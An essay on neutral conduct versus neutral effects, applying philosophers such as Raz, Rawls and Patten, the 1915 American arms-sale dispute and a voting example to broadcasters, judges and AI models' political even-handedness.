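# Neutral conduct and neutral effects in AI models, broadcasting and the courts

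## Two meanings of neutrality

Neutrality is the position of someone who takes neither side in a dispute. States declare it in wars, liberal philosophers ask it of governments, and people commonly expect it of judges, broadcasters and, more recently, the AI models that answer their questions about politics. The word has two meanings that often, but not always, apply together. A person can be neutral in conduct, by treating both sides alike, or neutral in effect, by helping or harming both sides to the same degree.

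In a book about universities and politics, the philosopher Alan Montefiore (1975) described two children who quarrel and each ask their father for support. The father knows that if he stays out of it, or helps or hinders both children equally, the older child, who is stronger and more resourceful, will win. Montefiore's working definition counted equal help or hindrance as neutral, so remaining neutral here means letting the stronger child win. Montefiore remarked that to the weaker child this "may look like a very odd form of neutrality". Iwasa (2010) quotes the passage in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* and follows the legal philosopher Joseph Raz in concluding that acting neutrally and acting fairly are different things.

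### Conduct, effect, aim and perception

The father who stays out of the quarrel shows behavioural neutrality, a property of conduct. The actor takes no side and would act the same way if the sides were swapped. The side-swap test checks this by exchanging the two sides in a case or a request and seeing whether each now gets the treatment the other got before. The father passes because he would still have stayed out of the quarrel if the younger child had been the strong one.

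The younger, weaker child does not get outcome neutrality, which is a property of results. Conduct is outcome-neutral if it helps or harms each side equally, compared with some stated starting point. If that starting point is an even contest, the father can be outcome-neutral only by siding with the younger child. He would then grant the younger child's request for support but refuse the same request from the older child.

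Neutral conduct can have unequal effects even when nobody is bullying anyone. In *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), Patten describes a local authority that opens a playing field to any group that wants to use it for a team sport. Many people want to play softball, but too few want to play cricket to make up a game. Everyone has the same permission, but softball players get nearly all the benefit. Patten also imagines a philanthropist with two worthy projects to fund, who can give them equal sums or whatever sums would bring them closest to equal success. These two approaches generally require different sums, so the philanthropist has to choose between them.

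Neutrality of aim means that the actor does not intend to favour a side, whatever its conduct or effects turn out to be. In another of Patten's sporting cases, an authority short of money puts a special tax on lacrosse, purely because lacrosse fans are keen enough to go on paying. The authority has nothing against the game and only wants revenue, yet the tax plainly singles out one group.

Perceived neutrality means that people on each side judge the conduct fair to them. It depends on the audience as much as on the actor, so it is distinct from both neutral conduct and neutral effects. In what researchers call the hostile media effect, repeatedly found in studies, people with strong views on an issue see even-handed news coverage of it as biased against their own side. Opponents can therefore both feel wronged by the same report. Trust can also exist without neutrality. Stray, Yang and colleagues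 (2026) note in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that a mediator with close ties to a conflict is sometimes effective. For AI models, though, they base their definition of political neutrality on perception, and define the neutral answer to a contested question as the one that wins as much approval as possible from the opposing groups while keeping that approval equal between them.

### What an effect is counted from

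To help a side is to leave it better off than it would be under some baseline, so a claim of equal effect has no definite meaning until the baseline is specified. In Montefiore's example of two children quarrelling over a toy, suppose the older child gets it nine times in ten when the two are left alone. The father's staying out can then be described in three ways, depending on the baseline. If the baseline is a house with no father, staying out changes neither child's chances, and he is neutral in effect as well as in conduct. If the baseline is an equal chance for each child, staying out leaves the younger one forty percentage points short. If the baseline is the father's past practice, and he has always stepped in for the younger child, staying out makes that child worse off.

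Raz found the same difficulty between states. In an example that Iwasa reports, Uruguay has no dealings with either Ethiopia or Somalia, which are at war, but could supply a commodity that is useful to both and scarce in only one. If withholding help counts as hindrance, Uruguay is not neutral until it starts supplying the country where the commodity is scarce. On the common understanding of neutrality, however, Uruguay would breach its neutrality if it started supplying one party with militarily useful goods after the fighting had begun. Wojciech Sadurski, another legal philosopher, answered that neutrality depends on what the warring parties could rationally expect from outsiders. Iwasa replies that such expectations vary with the assumptions each party makes. Raz concluded that there are always rival baselines and no rational grounds for preferring one. That may be too strong, since a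 contract or a long-standing practice sometimes gives a fairly good reason to prefer a particular baseline. But the choice still has to be justified, and it settles part of the dispute over whether the conduct is neutral.

### A broadcaster, a judge and an AI model

When a broadcaster covers a strike, the sides are the employer and the union. In an election they are the parties and candidates, of which there may be many. A broadcaster can help a side through its conduct, by giving it more airtime, the last word, a gentle interviewer, or a headline that uses its name for the dispute. Anyone with a recording can examine this conduct. A broadcaster can also help a side through its effect on the audience, for example by persuading viewers to support the union. Equal airtime does not guarantee that both sides gain equal support, because one may have the better spokesman or the better case. British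 broadcasting rules use the term "due impartiality", which means impartiality that is adequate and appropriate to the subject and need not mean equal time. The word "due" allows broadcasters to avoid false balance, which is giving two positions equal standing when the evidence for them is very unequal. A programme that splits its hour between a vaccine researcher and a guest who believes that vaccines contain microchips would pass a crude side-swap test but misinform its viewers.

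In court the sides are the parties to the case. A judge who owns shares in the defendant company could help it long before the verdict, by allowing extra time to file papers or excluding a damaging document. The verdict itself usually cannot help both parties equally, and a judge who gave each side half of what it asked for, whatever the law and the evidence, would be doing the job badly. It therefore makes sense to ask about effects only against a baseline other than equal help, such as the judgment that a colleague without the shares would have reached. Courts deal with the problem mainly through recusal, a judge's withdrawal from a case because of an interest in it or a reasonable doubt about impartiality. Since reasonable doubt can be enough, a judge who would have treated both parties alike may still have to withdraw. Withdrawal can also favor one side, for example where a new judge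 means months of delay and delay suits the defendant.

The newest of the three settings is a conversation with an AI model about a contested policy. If a user asks whether the government should tax carbon, the sides are the people for and against the tax, most of whom are not in the conversation. Stray and colleagues identify the sides on 20 American issues using one survey question for each, such as whether abortion should be legal, to avoid placing every dispute on a single scale from liberal to conservative. They concede that an issue may have more than two sides, and that people may disagree about which positions should count as a side.

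Help from a model could be a well-argued essay for a campaigner, a fact that happens to favour one side, or a refusal when the other side asks. A model that refuses everybody resembles the father in his chair. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) include refusal among eight ways of approximating neutrality in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, but warn that it could keep a minority group from learning its rights. Equal willingness to help has a version of the softball problem, because a model may write equally good essays for both sides and still give most of its help to the side whose supporters ask more often. Help could also mean changing users' opinions. Silence is a strange baseline for that kind of help because, as Stray and colleagues argue, a model that never changed anyone's political views would have to hide the facts most likely to change them.

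### How developers steer and test a model

The AI models in this report are language models, computer programs that produce text using patterns learned from a very large amount of writing. Nobody writes their answers in advance. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) describes models as "not explicitly programmed" and as learning from a broad range of data. Fisher and colleagues trace some of the bias in models to the training text and some to the people whose feedback shapes later training, and they add that the bias is often unintentional. A developer can therefore aim to be neutral and still release a model whose answers favor one side.

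One way developers can steer a model's answers is through the system prompt, a set of overarching instructions that the model receives before a conversation begins. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic says it uses this prompt to tell its models, among other things, not to volunteer political opinions. The company says this method is not foolproof but can make a substantial difference.

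A model specification is a document in which a developer publishes how its models should behave. It is a poor guide to how they do behave. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI usually aims its specification up to three months ahead of its models' present conduct and writes it chiefly for human readers. Such documents can also mix the senses of neutrality. OpenAI promises that in its own products it will never use system messages to "intentionally compromise objectivity", a promise that an accidental slant would not break. Anthropic's equivalent document is a constitution for Claude. In a passage quoted in *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), a paper on whether AI systems play down their makers' controversies, Anthropic says it wants people across the political spectrum to rightly see Claude as fair, and wants Claude to be even-handed. The passage covers both perception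 and conduct, and the word "rightly" links them by requiring that Claude deserve to be seen as fair.

Testers often study a model's conduct by giving it paired prompts, which are matching requests from opposite political sides, and comparing the answers. When there are thousands of answers, they may use an automated grader, a language model that applies written criteria in place of human raters. Anthropic used one of its own Claude models in this way. *NewsBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI news reporting, started from editorial standards drawn up by experts and calibrated its neutrality grader on about 300 prompts and responses that already had reference verdicts. It then tested the grader on about 160 new pairs. *NewsBench* does not claim that its definition of neutrality is the only one or the best. Such a grader also receives only the text of an answer, so it has no information about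 how the answer affected the reader.

For a broadcaster, a judge or an AI model, we therefore need to ask which kind of neutrality the rules require and how anyone could measure whether the actor has achieved it. *Neutrality, Political*, an overview of the idea in liberal thought, says the choice between neutral intentions and equal impact must reflect the deeper values behind the demand for neutrality. A court and a newsroom have no obvious reason to make the same choice.

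Each kind of neutrality also has to be measured differently. An auditor can inspect conduct directly by swapping the sides and comparing the treatment. To measure perception, a researcher has to ask people on each side. To measure effects, a researcher has to compare outcomes with the baseline, ideally through an experiment in which only some people see the programme or the answer. Even then, Fisher and colleagues think neutral consequences are hard to establish because outcomes are uncertain. They are even more pessimistic about measuring aim, because nobody can fully discern what a decision-maker intended.

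## The philosophical case for and against equal effects

Montefiore defined being neutral in a conflict as trying, as well as one can, to help or hinder the parties equally. He accepted that one must therefore work out what an act will do before knowing whether it is neutral. Because the definition concerns what one tries to do, it allows for honest mistakes. An aid agency that sends medicines to the field hospitals of two armies, based on its best estimate of what each lacks, is still neutral if one hospital turns out to have had a full store. An agency that sends identical crates without considering their effects does not meet the definition, even if it looks even-handed.

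### Raz on equal help

Joseph Raz set a stricter standard, which he called principled neutrality, in the passages of *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that Iwasa quotes. The actor must be able to affect the parties' fortunes, must help or hinder them equally, and must act as it does because it sees the equal effect as a reason. Raz used the term by-product neutrality for cases where the effects are equal but the actor had some other reason. A printer who makes posters for both candidates because both pay, and whose posters happen to win each the same number of votes, is neutral only in this second sense. The well-meaning agency whose medicines give one side an advantage in the war is not neutral in either sense.

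Raz added that neutrality has no bearing on acts that neither help nor hinder. We therefore need to know when a failure to help counts as a hindrance, and his Uruguay example led to two conflicting answers. International lawyers have disagreed similarly about interrupted trade. Suppose a country has for years sold grain to only one of two neighbours, and the two now go to war. Some lawyers hold that it must keep up the deliveries, because stopping them would hurt a customer who relied on them. Others hold that it may trade with either neighbour, so long as it supports both equally. On the first view, not helping takes a side when it ends help that a party had good reason to expect. This test is usable, but it also protects any advantage that party already had.

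Raz also distinguished narrow from comprehensive neutrality. Narrow neutrality covers only the activities and resources that the parties want only because they are in conflict, such as weapons. Comprehensive neutrality covers everything relevant to the conflict. A country that sells food to one army and weapons to neither is narrowly neutral, but it is not comprehensively neutral, because the food helps that army fight.

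This distinction matters for governments because liberal philosophers have asked the state to be neutral between conceptions of the good, or views of what makes a life worth living. Raz thought that "the whole of life, so to speak, is involved" in a conflict between such conceptions. Schools, taxes and working hours all affect how well a person can live as a monk or as a racing driver, so the state would need comprehensive neutrality, which Raz thought impossible. Sadurski answered that one can separate the resources that matter to a particular dispute from those that do not. Better sports grounds or more chances to travel do little for a man whom an atheist state prevents from becoming a priest, so the state can consider only what he needs for the priesthood. Iwasa objects that letting him become a priest already favours religious freedom over the atheist community that other citizens want.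 That is a fair objection to state neutrality, but it does not apply to narrower conflicts such as elections, where airtime clearly matters to the contest and the price of the candidates' food does not.

Raz wrote that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and Fisher and colleagues drew on this remark when they argued that AI models can approximate a neutrality they cannot fully reach. Iwasa, however, reads Raz as denying that the liberal state can even approximate neutrality, and offers a numerical example in support. Two citizens want the state to supply a measurable good, one at level −4 and the other at level 6. A state that supplies 1 is neutral because it is five units from each. If a third citizen wants exactly 1, no level is equally far from all three. Iwasa adds that the state could come closer to neutrality by supplying an absurd amount that nobody wants, such as 1,000. The distances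 would then be 1,004, 999 and 994, which are nearly equal as ratios, but the absolute gap between the best-served and worst-served citizens would be ten units, up from five when the state supplies 1. Even with one good and three people, we have to choose a measure of inequality before we can say which policy is more neutral.

### Why Rawls gave up equal effects

Many of the liberals whom Raz criticised had never promised equal effects. Rawls (1988), in *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good*, distinguished procedural neutrality, neutrality of aim and neutrality of effect. A procedure is neutral if one can justify it without appealing to any moral values, or by appealing only to values such as impartiality, consistency and an equal chance for each side to state its case. Rawls did not claim that his own theory was procedurally neutral, because its principles of justice have moral content.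 A state has neutrality of aim if it does not design its institutions to favour one religion or philosophy of life. Neutrality of effect would require the state to do nothing that makes people more likely to adopt one such view than another, unless it compensated for that influence.

Rawls kept a form of neutrality of aim and abandoned neutrality of effect as impracticable. He argued that any just constitution will influence which views last and win followers, and that it is futile to try to counteract those influences or even to find out how deep they go.

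The first half of this argument is strong. If the law lets people leave a strict sect and lets their children meet outsiders, some sects will shrink, and a state could prevent this only by restricting the freedom to leave. The second half holds for whole constitutions over generations but not for every policy. A town that moves its only polling station can count how many supporters of each party now need a car to reach it, and can provide a bus. Nobody can equalise all effects, but that does not excuse ignoring a large effect that is easy to see and correct.

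Rawls's argument also applies mainly to a way of life's popularity, meaning how many people adopt it. Patten, drawing on Raz, distinguishes this from realizability, meaning how easily its followers can live by it. Sadurski thought that neutrality about which views people adopt was an impossible burden, but that a state could be neutral about people's chances of living by the views they already have. Realizability is easier to measure than popularity, because one can ask existing followers what stands in their way. But equal realizability is still demanding. The open playing field described earlier gave softball and cricket players the same permission, but did not come close to making their sports equally easy to play.

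In 1989 the philosopher Will Kymlicka gave liberals a better reason than Rawls's for not requiring equal effects. He contrasted consequential neutrality, under which government action has equal consequences for different ways of life, with justificatory neutrality, under which the government does not justify its action by ranking ways of life. Patten restates the case that Kymlicka and Richard Arneson made against the consequential version. Boring or unpopular ways of life are less likely to survive when people have basic liberties than when a system locks people into them. A fair distribution of wealth makes life harder for people with expensive tastes. Liberals do not think the state owes compensation to them or to followers of unpopular ways of life, so liberals cannot believe in a general duty to equalise effects. Unlike Rawls's argument, this one would still hold if we could measure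 and correct every effect perfectly.

Defining neutrality by a policy's reasons will not persuade someone who thinks liberals should be less comfortable with the fact that some groups lose. Raz told an interviewer that neutrality as Rawls and others understood it means ignoring highly relevant information, including how policies affect people's chances of a fulfilling life, and that this ignorance is unlikely to produce an equal impact. Iwasa calls the notions of neutrality in Rawls and Ronald Dworkin "no more than rhetoric". The complaint is partly about the word "neutral". A government that calls itself neutral while one group predictably loses should at least say that it means neutral reasons, not neutral results.

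Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *A Political Liberal Interpretation of Liberal Neutrality* (2012), a post on a group blog about political philosophy, defines a neutral policy as one that is publicly justified, which requires that each person it coerces has a sufficient reason of their own to comply. Such a policy need not have equal effects, but effects still matter indirectly, because a law that wrecks a group's way of life may leave its members with no such reason.

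### Arneson's autopsy and Patten's repair

Arneson used the case of an established church to show that judging neutrality by a policy's reasons also has a problem. Suppose legislators give the majority's religion official status. They don't know whether it is true or valuable, but they expect the link to increase the state's authority because most citizens belong to that church. Their aim is effective government, and they justify the policy without ranking any religion above another. The policy is therefore neutral in both aim and justification, even though an official church is one of the clearest departures from neutrality.

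Arneson later rejected the whole idea in *Liberal neutrality on the good: An Autopsy* (2003). Against the rule that a state must never act on a judgment about which pursuits are worthwhile, he imagined a government that receives a windfall and can subsidise opera at no cost to taxpayers. If opera is valuable and nobody pays for the subsidy, it is hard to see who has been wronged. Patten suggests that fans of contemporary musicals may be. If the subsidy draws some of the audience for musicals to opera, musicals may become more expensive and get worse, and people who don't enjoy opera will bear that loss. The burden is real but small, and Patten concedes that a modest subsidy could be defensible if it kept opera from disappearing.

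Patten defends a weaker principle than the one Arneson rejected. He treats neutrality as a standing reason that other reasons can outweigh, not as a prohibition. He also changes what the state has to equalise. Neutrality of intentions concerns the state's reasons for a policy, and neutrality of effects concerns the policy's expected effects. Patten's neutrality of treatment concerns the policy itself, which must accommodate rival conceptions of the good equally. If a state taxes the goods used in one way of life at 15 per cent and those used in its rival at 25 per cent, it treats the two ways of life unequally, whatever its motive and even if neither gains or loses followers.

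A state can accommodate people equally in several ways. It can stay out, as when it separates church and state and leaves people to spend their money as they like. It can provide things that nearly everyone needs, such as a fire brigade that serves synagogues and squash clubs alike. Or it can support rival pursuits individually, building a skateboard park for some residents and a swimming pool for others. None of these methods guarantees that people's pursuits will succeed equally. Patten calls staying out the purest method, but says a state sometimes has good reason to choose another. He allows in a footnote that a suitable form of neutrality of effects might help it choose.

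Patten supports equal accommodation because he thinks people should have a fair opportunity to live by the values they actually hold. That reason is not itself neutral, and critics have long thought this defeats the argument. Michael Perry, whom Iwasa quotes, argued that neutral politics can have no neutral justification, because choosing neutrality over theocracy favours one conception of politics. Patten accepts that the justification is not neutral but argues that the policy can still be, which seems right. For example, the United States could stay neutral in a quarrel between Denmark and Norway in order to keep Sweden's friendship.

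It is less certain that neutrality of treatment escapes the problem of baselines. Patten says the view needs a measure of what the state provides that does not depend on the results, and that in at least some cases we have one, such as money. It is harder to find one for a law that closes all shops on Sundays. Everyone gets the same day off, but only Christians get their own sabbath. The law treats everyone equally if the benefit is described as "Sunday", but not if it is described as "one's day of worship". To choose between these descriptions, we have to ask what the day off is good for, which is partly a question about effects. Patten himself raises the possibility that fairness requires the state to equalise how well people succeed, which would often mean treating them unequally.

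### Inaction and the status quo

Much of the appeal of equal effects comes from an argument about inaction. Someone who could step in and knows which side will otherwise win seems to choose the winner by staying out, as the father does in Montefiore's example. Iwasa makes a similar point about libertarian government, which suits libertarians better than anyone else, even though some people propose it as the neutral option because it does so little.

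The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein went further and denied that a government can stay out at all. His example was the Supreme Court's 1905 decision in *Lochner v. New York*. As Reason's *Lochner and Liberty* recounts, New York had forbidden bakeries to employ anyone for more than ten hours a day or sixty hours a week, and the Court struck down the limit, five votes to four, as a violation of liberty of contract. In "Lochner's Legacy" (1987), Sunstein argued that the Court had treated the existing distribution of wealth and entitlements under the common law, the judge-made law of property and contract, as a natural starting point, so that leaving it alone looked neutral and a law that helped bakers looked partisan. But the common law was itself the work of government. Courts had made the rules of the market in which a baker accepted a fourteen-hour day, and sheriffs enforced them.

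Sunstein extended the argument in *The Partial Constitution* (1993). He used the term "status quo neutrality" for treating what people now have as the baseline, including their property, income, legal rights and even preferences. He wrote that government must have a reason for what it does, and may keep the status quo only if independent reasons support it.

The best replies are in Bennett's *Of Gnarled Pegs and Round Holes* (1994), a review of Sunstein's book. Bennett points out that Sunstein himself eloquently defends existing property, on the grounds that secure holdings let people plan and invest and give them some independence from the whim of the state. Bennett then asks how "reason" should weigh these benefits against everything else. If judges examine each new regulation separately, a long series of reasonable exceptions could destroy the security that made property worth protecting.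 If they weigh all the regulations together, every new proposal reopens every old one, so nobody can rely on what was decided before.

Bennett also points out that Sunstein relies on the status quo. Sunstein advocated extensive regulation of broadcasters, including rights of public access, but only "mild regulatory efforts" for newspapers. American law had long regulated broadcasting heavily and the press lightly, and many commentators thought the difference unprincipled. Bennett suggests that this difference would have been an obvious target for someone reasoning from scratch.

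These replies show how disruptive it would be to do without a settled baseline, but not that the baseline is neutral. Stability and planning are reasons for leaving things as they are, and Sunstein had asked for such reasons. His argument is also weaker the further an actor is from the rules that produced the imbalance. A government that enforces contracts has helped put the baker in a weak position, whereas a passer-by who declines to join a brawl did nothing to make one of the fighters stronger. The passer-by may still have a duty to intervene, but it would be a duty to prevent harm rather than to be neutral.

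Sunstein's historical claims have held up less well than his philosophical ones. In *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* (2003), David Bernstein questioned whether the justices of that period saw the common law as part of nature or were trying to preserve a "natural" distribution of wealth. He read them as protecting areas of individual liberty. Sunstein responded in *Reply Lochnering* (2003) that his original article "was not a work of legal history", and he praised Bernstein's as an extremely valuable addition. He maintained that the Court had used common law baselines to question legislation, and that this was closely connected with its narrow view of the state's power to regulate. His point about baselines does not depend on what the justices were thinking in 1905.

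### American arms and the British blockade

Ten years after *Lochner*, two governments argued over equal rules and equal effects with much more at stake. When war broke out in Europe in 1914, the United States allowed private firms to sell arms to either side. The U.S. State Department told traders that year that American neutrality law did not prohibit them from selling contraband, including arms and ammunition, to any country at war. Traders sold at their own risk, since a belligerent could seize the cargo and the U.S. government would not intervene.

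Of the two sides, only Britain and its allies could collect what they bought in this open market, because the British navy blockaded their enemies. A note from Washington to London of 5 November 1915, printed in *Nelson's history of the war*, describes the blockade as meant to cut off all trade with the two empires, including goods sent through their neutral neighbours.

On 29 June 1915 Austria-Hungary's foreign minister, Istvan von Burian, accepted that the United States aimed to be neutral but asked it to be neutral in effect as well. In *Austro-Hungarian Protest Regarding Shipment of U.S. Munitions to Britain*, Burian (1915) said he was convinced that the Americans intended the strictest neutrality and meant to keep to the letter of the treaties. But he said the war had developed, independently of their will, in a way that defeated their intention, and he asked them to restore "strict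 parity" between the two sides.

Burian supported the demand by pointing to the scale of the arms trade. He argued that American arms makers had enlarged their plants, built new ones and drawn in workers from other trades, all to fill orders from one side, so the United States was doing more than protecting its peacetime trade. He suggested that Congress could embargo arms, or that the government could threaten to stop exporting food and raw materials to the Allies unless they let legitimate trade in those goods reach Germany and Austria-Hungary.

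President Woodrow Wilson was inclined only to acknowledge the protest. His secretary of state, Robert Lansing, wanted to give a full answer for American readers, many of whom objected to the arms trade on moral grounds. Lansing explained in *The Secretary of State to President Wilson* that "home consumption would be the real purpose" and answering Austria only the nominal one. The reply he sent on 12 August was therefore partly meant to persuade Americans, but its arguments are good enough to deserve an answer.

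The reply denied that neutrals had any duty to make up for one side's weakness at sea. Such a duty would oblige every neutral country "to sit in judgment on the progress of the war" and to cut its trade with whichever side was winning at sea. The duty could not be limited to arms, because a country that controlled the sea might have plenty of guns but be short of food or clothing, and neutrals would then have to withhold those too. The same reasoning would also require neutrals to offset superiority on land, so a well-armed country would lose the right to buy from them while a badly armed one would keep it. In Raz's terms, Burian wanted parity in the supply of weapons, and Lansing answered that Burian's principle led to comprehensive neutrality, which no trading nation could practise.

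Lansing also had a precedent from the Boer War, when British patrols kept arms from reaching the two South African republics and left them in almost exactly the position Austria-Hungary was now in. Germany still sold Britain hundreds of thousands of kilos of explosives, gunpowder and other munitions, and Austria-Hungary sold it smaller quantities. This is a side-swap test with real countries. When the Central Powers were the neutral sellers and Britain was the buyer that controlled the sea, they followed the rule they now called unneutral.

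The Hague Conventions of 1907, to which both governments appealed, cover neutral trade in arms. Under Article 7 of the Fifth Convention, on land war, a neutral power need not prevent the export of arms to either belligerent. The Thirteenth Convention, on naval war, has a matching article. Article 9 of the Fifth Convention requires a neutral that does restrict such exports to apply the restriction impartially to both sides. These rules require equal application but do not mention equal results. According to *Some Questions of International Law in the European War*, a legal article from the war years, even critics of the American trade generally admitted that existing law did not oblige neutral governments to stop it. Burian called Article 7 a "formal pretext" and appealed to the wider principles of international law.

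Equal application could not settle the dispute, however, because an embargo on arms sales to all belligerents would have treated them just as equally as allowing sales to all. But the two policies would have left the Allies in very different positions. Several other neutral countries had imposed embargoes. When the U.S. State Department reviewed these in 1915, it could not tell whether the motive in some cases was strict neutrality, fear of the belligerents, retaliation or a wish to conserve supplies.

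In the American view, the difference between them was timing. The preamble to the Thirteenth Convention says that a neutral should not in principle alter its rules during a war, except where experience has shown that it must to protect its own rights. Burian read the exception as permission for an embargo. Lansing replied that it existed for the neutral's benefit, and that only the neutral could decide when to use it. He cited a German authority, Paul Einicke, who thought that a wartime ban could violate neutrality if it was meant to unexpectedly cut off a party that had relied on the supply. Wilson, in *President Wilson to the Secretary of State*, agreed that any interference at that stage with the belligerents' right to buy arms "would be construed as an unneutral act".

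The best defence of a status quo baseline is that changing a rule once its effects are known amounts to choosing whom to help, even if the new rule applies to everybody. This argument does not assume that the status quo is natural or fair. Before a war begins, a government choosing its rule on arms sales may not know which side the rule will help, but once the fighting has started, it does. The same reasoning counts against rewriting the rules of an election after the first votes are in.

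The defence has limits. A rule can be old, general and faithfully applied, and still predictably favour one side. Anyone in 1907 could have foreseen that a right to buy arms overseas would be worth most to the country with the largest navy. Lansing also argued from the rule's effects. He said that if neutrals had to stop selling arms in wartime, every country would have to stockpile them in peacetime, and aggressors that had prepared for war would have the advantage over peaceful nations that had not. This argument compares the effects of two rules across all future wars instead of counting gains and losses in one.

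In 1916 the Americans had a small chance to show that they would apply their rule to the other side, when a German merchant submarine, the *Deutschland*, got through the blockade and reached the United States in July. The Allies protested, but Lansing (1916), in *U.S. Reaction to Official Allied Protest to Regarding Status of Submarines*, rejected their arguments and maintained that unarmed submarines of any nation were merchant vessels and could trade. The decision is decent evidence of neutral conduct on that point. It did little to even out the effects, since submarines could carry far less than the cargo crossing to Britain and France by ship.

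## When equal treatment produces equal effects

The American rule on arms sales would have helped both sides about equally if the Central Powers had matched the Allies in ships, money and access to the Atlantic. So whether equal treatment has equal effects depends on how similar the two sides' circumstances are.

### Swapping the sides

Let x stand for everything an actor receives, such as a user's request or the papers in a case, and let C(x) stand for what the actor does in response. Let s stand for exchanging the two sides wherever they appear. If x is "write a speech for the carbon tax", then sx is "write a speech against the carbon tax". An actor is behaviourally neutral if, for every x,

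C(sx) = sC(x).

The left side of the equation is what the actor does after the sides are swapped. The right side is what it did originally, with the sides swapped and everything else unchanged. A model that writes a rousing speech for a tax and a grudging one against it fails this test, even though it complied with both requests. The speeches cannot match word for word, since the arguments against a tax are not the arguments for it reversed, so a tester has to decide which features should match, such as length, warmth, caveats and quality of evidence.

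The mathematician Kenneth May published almost the same condition in 1952, for votes between two options. A voting rule is neutral in May's sense if reversing every vote reverses the decision. With votes for one option written as 1 and votes for the other as −1, this means that f(−v) = −f(v), where f is the rule and v is the full list of votes. According to May's theorem, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, majority rule is the only rule that accepts every possible combination of votes, treats all voters equally, is neutral between the options and responds positively when voters change their minds. Although it is neutral, majority rule always decides a 700-to-300 vote for the larger side, because it counts the votes for each option and ignores the options' names.

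A rule can break May's condition and still be good. If a jury needs a two-thirds majority to convict and otherwise acquits, reversing the votes does not always reverse the verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the presumption of innocence as a possible justification for such a rule. A criminal court may therefore have good reason not to be neutral between conviction and acquittal, even if its judge treats the lawyers on both sides equally.

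### From conduct to effects

Let w stand for everything besides the actor's conduct that affects the result, including how many people are on each side, what resources they have, how readily they respond to help and where the baseline leaves them. Let A(y, w) be side A's gain from conduct y in world w, meaning its position after the conduct minus its position in the baseline, and let B(y, w) be side B's gain, measured the same way. Conduct y is outcome-neutral in world w if A(y, w) = B(y, w).

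If we exchange the sides in both the conduct and the world, we have only renamed them, so B's gain is now what A's was before: B(sy, sw) = A(y, w). Suppose also that the swap leaves the world unchanged, sw = w, and leaves the whole run of requests unchanged, sx = x, because each side asks for the same things equally often. Then equal effects follow in two steps:

1. The actor's conduct is y = C(x). Since x = sx, behavioural neutrality gives y = C(sx) = sC(x) = sy, so the conduct is also unchanged by the swap.
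2. Therefore B(y, w) = B(sy, sw) = A(y, w).

The proof fails if sw differs from w. Montefiore's father treats both children alike, but one is stronger, so exchanging them changes the situation. The effects may still be equal by chance, as when one side's larger numbers offset its weaker response, but neutral conduct no longer guarantees this. Equal effects do not guarantee equal treatment either, since an actor can produce them by favouring whichever side is behind.

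This result closely resembles Curie's principle in physics, which holds that an effect cannot be less symmetric than its cause. The Oxford Companion to the History of Modern Science's *symmetry and symmetry breaking* (2003) describes a complication that physicists met in the 1950s. A symmetric outcome can be unstable, so what actually happens is lopsided, although the set of equally likely outcomes is still symmetric. For example, two equally popular petitions might appear on a website that lists the most-signed one first. A few early signatures put one of them on top, more people see it, and it wins by a landslide. Each petition had the same chance beforehand, and the ranking rule is neutral between them. When chance plays a part, the proof therefore shows that expected gains are equal, and one lopsided result is weak evidence of biased conduct.

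### Seven hundred voters and three hundred

Suppose an AI assistant reminds people to vote and tells them where their polling place is. Its users include 700 supporters of candidate A and 300 supporters of candidate B. It treats them all alike and raises turnout by 5 percentage points in both groups. The effect per person is equal, but A gains 35 votes and B gains 15.

For B to gain 35 votes as well, turnout among B's 300 supporters would have to rise by about 11.7 points (35/300). The assistant would have to be more than twice as effective with each B supporter, perhaps by sending extra reminders or offering lifts to the polls, and it would no longer be treating the two groups alike. If turnout without the assistant is 60 per cent in both groups, the results are as follows.

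| | Votes for A | Votes for B | A's lead | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 420 | 180 | 240 | 70% |
| Turnout up 5 points in both groups | 455 | 195 | 260 | 70% |
| 35 extra votes for each candidate | 455 | 215 | 240 | 67.9% |

Equal treatment keeps A's share of the vote the same but increases A's lead by 20. No policy that brings out extra voters can preserve both, because the share stays fixed only if the gains are in the ratio 7 to 3, and the lead stays fixed only if the gains are equal, which reduces A's share. So even when everyone agrees on the facts, "equal effect" can mean an equal effect on each person or an equal effect on each side's total.

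The difference can decide an election. A would win in every row of the table if only the assistant's users voted, but suppose B leads by 250 votes among other voters. Then B wins by 10 votes without the assistant, and A wins by 10 with equal treatment. B's supporters could fairly say that the assistant made them lose, though its developer could fairly reply that each of them got exactly the same help as A's supporters.

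Anyone who claims that some conduct has equal effects needs to fix five things:

- **The sides.** The same thousand users could also be split by age or region, and a third candidate would add another side.
- **The unit of benefit.** Votes, vote share and the chance of winning gave different answers above, and knowing where to vote is another possible unit.
- **The baseline.** If turnout among B's supporters were already 97 per cent, they could gain at most 3 points from any amount of help.
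- **The time span.** A reminder may bring out equal numbers this year but start a lasting habit of voting in only one group.
- **Persons or totals.** An average gain per supporter ignores how many supporters there are, while a total depends on it.

The last choice also arises when researchers measure approval instead of votes. Stray and colleagues compare the average approval of an AI answer on each side, so a small group counts as much as a large one. They note that one might instead prefer approval in proportion to the number of people on each side.

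American anti-discrimination law covers both unequal treatment and unequal effects. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means applying the same rule to everyone when it excludes one group at a much higher rate and lacks an adequate justification. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. The requirements excluded Black applicants at a far higher rate than white ones, and the company had not shown that they were related to ability to do the work. An employer that can show this may keep its requirement despite its unequal effects. Federal guidelines issued in 1978 treated a group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who were selected, as evidence of adverse impact if it was below four-fifths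 of the highest group's rate. The duties to avoid disparate treatment and disparate impact can conflict. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. The Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. In 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority.

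### Is neutrality impossible?

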